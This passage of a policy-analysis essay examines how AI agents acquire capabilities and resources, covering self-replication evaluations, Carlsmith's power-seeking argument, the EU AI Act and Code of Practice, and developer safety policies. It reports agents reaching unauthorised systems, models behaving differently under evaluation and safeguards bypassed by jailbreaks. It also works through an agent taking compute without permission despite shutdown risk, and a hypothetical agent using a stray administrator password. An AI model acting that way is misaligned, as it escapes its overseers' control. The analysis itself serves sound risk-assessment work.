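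The experiment also didn't let agents practise before writing their manuals. People usually write a manual after doing the job, and Voyager kept a program only after it had worked. An agent that practised first and then wrote down what it learned might do much better. The results are good evidence against assuming that an agent can write itself a useful manual on request, but they don't show that agents can't make useful tools.

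An agent with internet access may not have to write its own files. Li and colleagues counted about two million public ones. Finding a good one is harder, since they rated a typical public file 6.2 out of 12 for quality, compared with 10.1 for the files in their benchmark. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested how well agents choose files on 84 of the tasks. Scores were highest when the researchers told the agent to load all the right files. They fell when the agent had to decide what to load, and fell again when the researchers added irrelevant files, even though the right ones were always available.

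So far, agents seem better at using tools than at making or choosing them. The gains from supplied files support the acquisition view less than they might seem to, because people did much of the acquiring. This limitation matters less when assessing misuse, since a person who wants an agent to succeed can choose the files for it.

### Money, computing power and access

Other resources are harder for an agent to obtain just by writing a file. To run a large program, for example, it needs computing power, and usually money and an account to pay for it. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

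AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results for 11 of the evaluations. They cover four things a model would have to do:

- obtain a copy of its weights
- obtain computing power
- install itself on the new computers
- keep running there.

The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and keeping their access. These figures come from a December 2025 report on two years of testing (AI Security Institute, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), so they are probably too low for today's strongest models.

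AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time. Its tasks are simpler than the real actions, and a real attempt would require a model to complete several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are four steps and an agent has a 60% chance of success each time it tries one. With one attempt at each step, it completes all four with probability

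$$0.6^4 \approx 0.13$$

With up to three attempts at each step, the agent's chance of completing all four steps rises to about 77%. But if each failed attempt carries a 25% chance that somebody notices and shuts the agent down, its chance of completing them falls to about 48%. Agents with the same score on separate tasks can therefore pose very different risks, depending on how many attempts they get and how closely people are watching.

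People also give agents many resources deliberately. An agent that already has a working connection to a bank account, for example, doesn't need to be able to get one itself. AISI examined more than 1,000 public connectors that link AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let agents take actions such as making payments and trades, rather than only read or analyse data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check that the connectors worked.

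Better tools can also reduce the computation an agent needs. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and harness of an agent for cybersecurity tasks, which raised its score by nearly ten percentage points. The improved agent could reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text-processing budget the original needed. On the graded view, an assessor should therefore count in an agent's budget both the resources its owner plans to provide and those the agent could obtain for itself.

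### Being able to and being inclined to

Instructing a model to buy computing power in a test can show that the model is able to do so, but not how often it would do so without being asked, which is its *tendency*. A model can have the ability to rent a server without using it, as with Aristotle's rational powers.

Testing for a tendency requires a different experiment. An assessor could give the agent an ordinary job, leave more money or access within reach than the job requires, and see what it takes. The result may depend heavily on the job and on what the agent's training rewarded. Models may also behave differently during tests. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no signs of deliberate underperformance, but in a few cases a model noticed that it was being evaluated and acted differently.

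In reports published in August 2026, OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents in tests that year had reached systems and communication channels that nobody had given them access to. This is evidence of a tendency as well as an ability, at least under similar conditions, but it doesn't show how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

### Whether many goals give a reason to gain resources

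There is also a general argument for expecting more capable systems to seek resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers systems that make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and that understand fairly accurately what they could gain from power. Power here includes control over people and the physical environment. He argues that because power helps with a very wide range of objectives, such a system would by default have an *instrumental* reason to gain and keep it, meaning a reason to want it as a means to something else, even if nobody gave the system power as a goal.

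The reasoning is part of a longer argument about catastrophe by 2070, in which each premise assumes the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build planning systems of this kind that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to use.
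4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage.
5. Some of this will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls the original estimate subjective and highly unstable. He thinks this danger differs from ordinary accidents because the system would resist correction, whereas nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

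One objection is that the effort of acquiring resources and the risk of provoking a response may outweigh an agent's reason to gain them. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing its task with what it has. Extra computing power would raise this to 95%, but taking it without permission carries a 10% chance that somebody shuts the agent down first. Taking it would lower the overall chance to 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, so an agent that cares only about the task should not take it. If the task is much harder, and the extra power would raise the chance of success from 20% to 60%, taking it gives 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%, which is much better than 20%.

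The objection therefore limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. An agent with a modest task and good oversight has little reason to acquire more resources, but it has more reason to do so as the task becomes more ambitious or the oversight weaker. A sufficiently capable agent might also find ways to make shutdown less likely, and Carlsmith is worried about this kind of system. His argument is much less informative about a present-day agent asked to format a spreadsheet.

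Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a related conclusion without assuming that AI systems want anything. He treats them as artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. He then applies Aristotle's concept of *hypothetical necessity*. A house requires bricks and beams in a certain arrangement, although nothing in the bricks tends towards being a house. Similarly, if a developer trains a system to succeed at long projects and a user runs it where resources are limited, acquiring resources can become necessary for the end they have imposed.

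Fourie thinks other cases arise by accident. In the *Physics*, a man goes to the market for some other purpose and happens to meet someone who owes him money. An AI system may likewise gain something useful because its training, a user's request and the computers around it combine in a way nobody planned. No designer can foresee every such combination, and the necessary cases follow from the ends themselves, so Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as features of these systems and not expect to eliminate them as faults. For example, he suggests making systems plan over shorter periods so that they have less need for resources.

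The weak step in the argument is from what an end requires to what the system will do. A house requires bricks, but the builder doesn't have to go out and take them, because a merchant can deliver them. Similarly, a long project may require more computing power, but the agent doesn't have to obtain it itself. It could ask its user, or stop and report that it needs more. Hypothetical necessity explains why resources would be useful, but whether the agent seeks them itself depends on its training and on what its surroundings allow.

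Fourie's distinction between managing and eliminating instrumental goals is also less sharp than it sounds. If shortening the planning period removes a system's need for extra computing power, the developer has eliminated that instrumental goal in that system. His advice to look at the ends and the surroundings as well as the model still seems sensible, even if resource-seeking is avoidable.

### An ability that nobody has used

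An agent's ability to obtain resources might still matter even if its developer could show that it never tries to obtain anything it hasn't been given. For example, an agent that has never rented a server may be able to rent one as soon as somebody asks. Critics of the political scientist Robert Dahl made a similar point about power. Dahl defined power over someone as the capacity to get him to do what he would not otherwise do, but they objected that one could identify power with this approach only when somebody visibly exercised it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, notes that Morriss and others later called this mistake the "exercise fallacy".

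When a person misuses an agent, the person supplies the motive, so the agent needs no tendency of its own. By the time of its report, AISI had found a way around the safeguards against harmful requests in every system it had tested. For two systems released six months apart, experts needed ten minutes to get past one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the other's. When a developer publishes the weights, other people can cheaply remove the training to refuse and switch off any separate monitoring. A low tendency that the developer measured with its safeguards in place may then be a very poor guide to what the model will do for someone else.

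But some unused abilities to acquire things add little danger. A criminal with a credit card can already rent a server, and an agent that does it for her saves her only a few minutes. The ability matters more if it supplies expertise she lacks, or lets her run hundreds of operations she could not manage by hand.

People may have to respond to an AI system's ability before it is used. If agents become able to reliably pass a bank's identity checks, the bank has a reason to change the checks even if no agent has yet opened an account, because waiting for the first fraud would leave it less time to prepare.

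## What laws and company safety rules count

Lawmakers and AI companies must decide whether their rules should cover only the abilities a model already has, including unused ones, or also those it could acquire. The wording of the rules usually shows which facts about a model count, although they don't use the terms "first-order ability" and "second-order ability".

### Two routes in the EU AI Act

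The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models (those that can do a wide range of tasks) carry "systemic risk". Roughly, this means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market, for example through foreseeable harm to public health or security. Under Article 51, a model can enter this class in two ways.

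On the first route, the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those "recorded in the most advanced" models. Assessors establish this with technical methods that include "indicators and benchmarks". This is close to the present-competence view, since most benchmarks measure what a model can already do. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The amount of computation used to produce a model's skills is fairly easy to check, but two models trained with the same amount may differ greatly in how well they learn from a document.

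On the second route, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the first route requires, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include how adaptable the model is to learning new, distinct tasks and which tools it can access. This adaptability is a second-order ability, while access to tools is an opportunity, like the tennis player's racquet.

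The acquisition view therefore has a place in the law, though a modest one. Article 51 attaches no pass mark to adaptability, which is one consideration among several in a decision the Commission makes at its discretion. (The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since amended the 2024 Act to simplify how its rules take effect.)

### What the Code of Practice requires

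A company can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that it meets its duties under the Act, although following the code is not conclusive proof. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the small number of companies whose models carry systemic risk.

Companies that sign the Code agree to elicit a model's capabilities with the best available techniques, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, more computation and additional tools. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are worried about. Their tests must also match the conditions in which they expect people to use the model, including the tools it will have. The tests therefore have to cover what a skilled attacker could get the model to do, as well as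 how it already behaves.

On Harding and Sharadin's account, fine-tuning produces a second model, so the second model's skills would not belong to the first. Samwald and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining "model" broadly, so that one model can have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes and some with different tools. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk.

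The elicitation requirement does not include a budget. The Code's rules on protecting model weights, by contrast, describe one group of possible thieves as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the target. An outsider could check whether a test team had comparable resources. For elicitation, each developer has to work out what the relevant attackers could do, and a developer that assumes an amateur working for a weekend will get a more reassuring result. On the graded view, the elicitation rules would be better with a similar description of attackers.

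The Code also covers later improvements. Developers sort models into risk tiers, which they must define by measurable capabilities, and then apply a safety margin before deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for tests that failed to reveal everything the model could do. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk also includes "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks".

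Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate on some dangerous task and a model scores 35%. The developer thinks its tests may have missed 8 percentage points, and expects better tools to add 10 before the next assessment. Adding this 18-point margin brings the model to 53%, which is above the tier's threshold. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't give a figure, so another developer with the same score could allow 5 points and go ahead.

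Several of the Code's duties do come with periods attached:

| What the developer does | Period |
|---|---|
| Describes the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further | The next six months |
| Sends regulators an updated report on its most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Reviews whether its safety framework suits the way it expects to build and use models | The next 12 months |
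| Reassesses a model after a deliberate change, such as a new tool, that undermines its earlier case for safety | Before the change reaches the market |

Developers also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Together these duties come close to the graded view and include retesting. They suit skills that take engineers months to add. A skill that a model picks up from a document during a conversation would appear between two reports, so the developer would have to find it in the original tests or cover it with the margin.

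Setting the margin well requires estimating risk, and the Code calls for "state of the art" methods. Its glossary defines the phrase as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but does not identify methods that qualify. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on any. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail and estimate a probability for each. That is much harder for a general-purpose model in open-ended settings, because nobody can list everything it might be asked to do or learn.

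Jackson and colleagues also point out that most risk modelling would assess a whole system, including its tools and harness. The Code's safety chapter applies to models, though its signatories recognise that they should consider the software and computing power a model is reasonably likely to have. The choice between model and system affects which dangers an assessor finds. An assessor may miss the particular combination of tools that makes a model dangerous by studying only the model, or miss what the same model could do elsewhere by studying only one system.

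### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first voluntary safety policy in September 2023. An older version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards on a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. This was already more than a test of present competence, because a model that fell just short of a threshold would not pass.

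The first policy had expressed the distance as a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that a model should be far enough below the threshold that scaling up its training sixfold would not bring it there. An October 2024 review, included in Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026), found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. Staff could not predict the buffer with confidence using the company's techniques, so they relied on rough predictions and their observations. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

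The same review lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. A longer interval normally requires a wider margin. A developer that scales up its training sixfold every three months will have scaled it up 36-fold after six. A margin expressed only as a multiple is therefore hard to interpret without the date of the next test.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. So it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, instead of relying on that judgement alone. This was a sensible response to an uncertain test result, and it did not require Anthropic to claim that the model had the capability.

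Later that month, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite organised around *Risk Reports*, which quantify risk across all the company's deployed models, and roadmaps with detailed safety goals. The policy still has thresholds. Version 3.3, in force since 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and refined how the company updates its assessment of an individual model between regular reports.

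Unlike a simple comparison with a threshold, a quantified risk estimate can account for what people will add to a model. Whether it does depends on the period and the attackers it assumes. A report that gave a probability of harm without stating either would be less informative than the old buffer, which at least had a number, so reviewers could find that the company had failed to establish it.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, as clarified in version 3.1, covers AI that doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model could meet this threshold without improving itself, by helping engineers build more capable successors. The model would already have this ability, which matters because of the abilities other models would acquire.

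For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the comparison is based on reported commitments and practice, not on the wording of their current frameworks. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned copies to assess what the models could do if a skilled user improved them. It has therefore used the standard at least once, for a release it could not reverse. Google DeepMind has committed to assessing capabilities that could help an AI system "undermine human control". On its own, that phrase does not specify whether to test the model as it stands or allow for later improvements.

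The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation that eight developers reported for their leading models with the Code's requirements. The eight are these three companies, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers. One entry records flexible limits on how long a model can work in cybersecurity tests, and scoring that allows five attempts in tests related to weapons. Both methods give a model more resources during the test, which brings the result closer to what a persistent user could get, but they don't estimate what the model will be able to do in six months.

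### Limiting access instead of waiting for thresholds

All these rules require somebody to judge capabilities, and often to agree on the level at which they become dangerous. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, propose measures that people can take without that agreement. They are concerned with situations in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Because researchers do not yet understand well how a system's capabilities and tendencies contribute to such situations, the playbook concentrates on three things outside the model:

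- its *deployment context*, meaning what people use it for and where
- its *affordances*, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world
- its *permissions*, meaning what it has authorisation to do with them.

For example, a company might use an agent to answer customers' emails. The email account is an affordance, and the agent may have permission to write drafts but not to send them. Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether the agent needs the account, then considering every action the account would make possible, and then giving the agent only the permissions its task requires. Computer security specialists call this the principle of least privilege. In high-stakes settings such as power grids or military systems, the company should also consider whether a failure could spread to connected systems.

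The approach is especially useful when nobody knows what a model could learn. An agent without permission to send email is equally limited however well it writes, and the limit still holds if someone finds a better prompt. A company can also apply the approach today, without waiting for regulators to settle on a threshold. But people lose some of the benefit of capable agents, so the playbook advises weighing the benefits of wider permissions and lighter oversight against the risks.

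A company that restricts an AI agent's access still needs to assess what the agent can acquire. Limits on permissions work only if the agent can't get round them, for instance by finding a password or persuading an employee to widen its access. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions. They also describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have "acquired or could independently acquire" enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The words "could independently acquire" express the acquisition view. Under that view, a company would have to test whether its agent can exceed its permissions before relying on them.

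The approach also requires someone to control the deployment, so for published weights it is a poor substitute for estimating what others could turn the model into. It is more useful for hosted agents, whose permissions are easy to change and whose future skills are hard to predict.

### Who answers for an acquired capability

Whether a system has a capability is a separate question from whether anybody is responsible for it, which depends on what people did, knew and could have prevented. A system may have a dangerous capability through nobody's fault, and a developer may be at fault for skipping a test even if the system turns out to be harmless. Three cases show why it helps to establish what a system can do before judging who is responsible.

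Suppose a user downloads a model's published weights and fine-tunes them until the model can plan a cyberattack. The original model had only the potential to acquire this capability. The user is the obvious person to blame for an attack, since he gave the model the capability, but under the AI Act he probably does not take on the developer's duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question, and its *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

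For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the one-third limit is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Davidson and colleagues found that improvements to a trained model typically use less than 1% of the original training compute. Here that would be under 10²³ operations, less than a thirtieth of the limit. The rule spares people who make small, harmless changes from heavy paperwork, but it is based on the size of a change rather than the capability the change produces. It also doesn't determine whether the user is liable under other laws, such as computer crime laws.

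The original developer still has duties if it has signed the Code. Its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it releases the model, and the Code gives "fine-tuning attacks" as an example of what they should withstand. The developer is therefore responsible for what it could reasonably have foreseen and tested before release. If it tested carefully and somebody invented a far better training method three years later, it might have done nothing wrong, but the capability would be just as dangerous and defenders would still urgently need to know about it.

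In the second case, a company connects a hosted model to its payment system. The model's weights stay the same, but the model together with its new tool can now move money. The company made the connection, so it is best placed to set spending limits and decide who must approve a payment. The developer knows more about how the model behaves, including how often it misreads an invoice or follows instructions hidden in one. It would be reasonable to hold each responsible for the part it controls.

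The Code only partly fits this division. If a developer adds a payment tool to its own model, it must reassess the model before release if the tool materially undermines the case that the model is safe. When another company adds the tool, the developer's tests should already have covered the connection if it was foreseeable, for instance because the developer knew that customers had connected similar models to similar tools. A connection to ordinary payment software is probably foreseeable, but one to an unusual laboratory machine may not be. The safety chapter places no duties on the other company as a user of the model, even though that company may be the only one that knows the connection exists.

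In the third and hardest case, a manager asks an agent to finish a sales report. Some of the figures are in a database that the agent has no permission to open, but it finds an administrator's password in a shared folder and uses it, which nobody asked it to do. Before it found the password, the agent was able to acquire access to the database, and afterwards it has access. An assessor can say both without deciding whether the agent intended anything or deserves blame.

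The Code places duties only on the companies that sign it, even though its definition of "insider threats" includes hostile operations by AI models as well as by disgruntled employees. Signatories must isolate models to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must make a first report within five days of learning of that involvement. It must also analyse the causes, including the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed.

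These duties ensure that somebody investigates, but they do not settle how to divide the blame. In the example, an employee left the password in a shared folder, and the company that runs the agent gave it access to that folder. If the developer had seen the model use stray passwords in tests and told nobody, it would bear much of the responsibility. The manager, who only asked for a sales report, would bear very little. If the developer had warned its customers and recommended keeping passwords out of the agent's reach, and the company had ignored the warning, the company would bear more of the responsibility.

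In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems that nobody had given them access to. Developers can no longer easily claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable, so it is more reasonable to expect them to test for it before release. An assessment should also include access that an agent obtained without permission, because an agent that has the password to a database, for example, can read it until someone changes the password.
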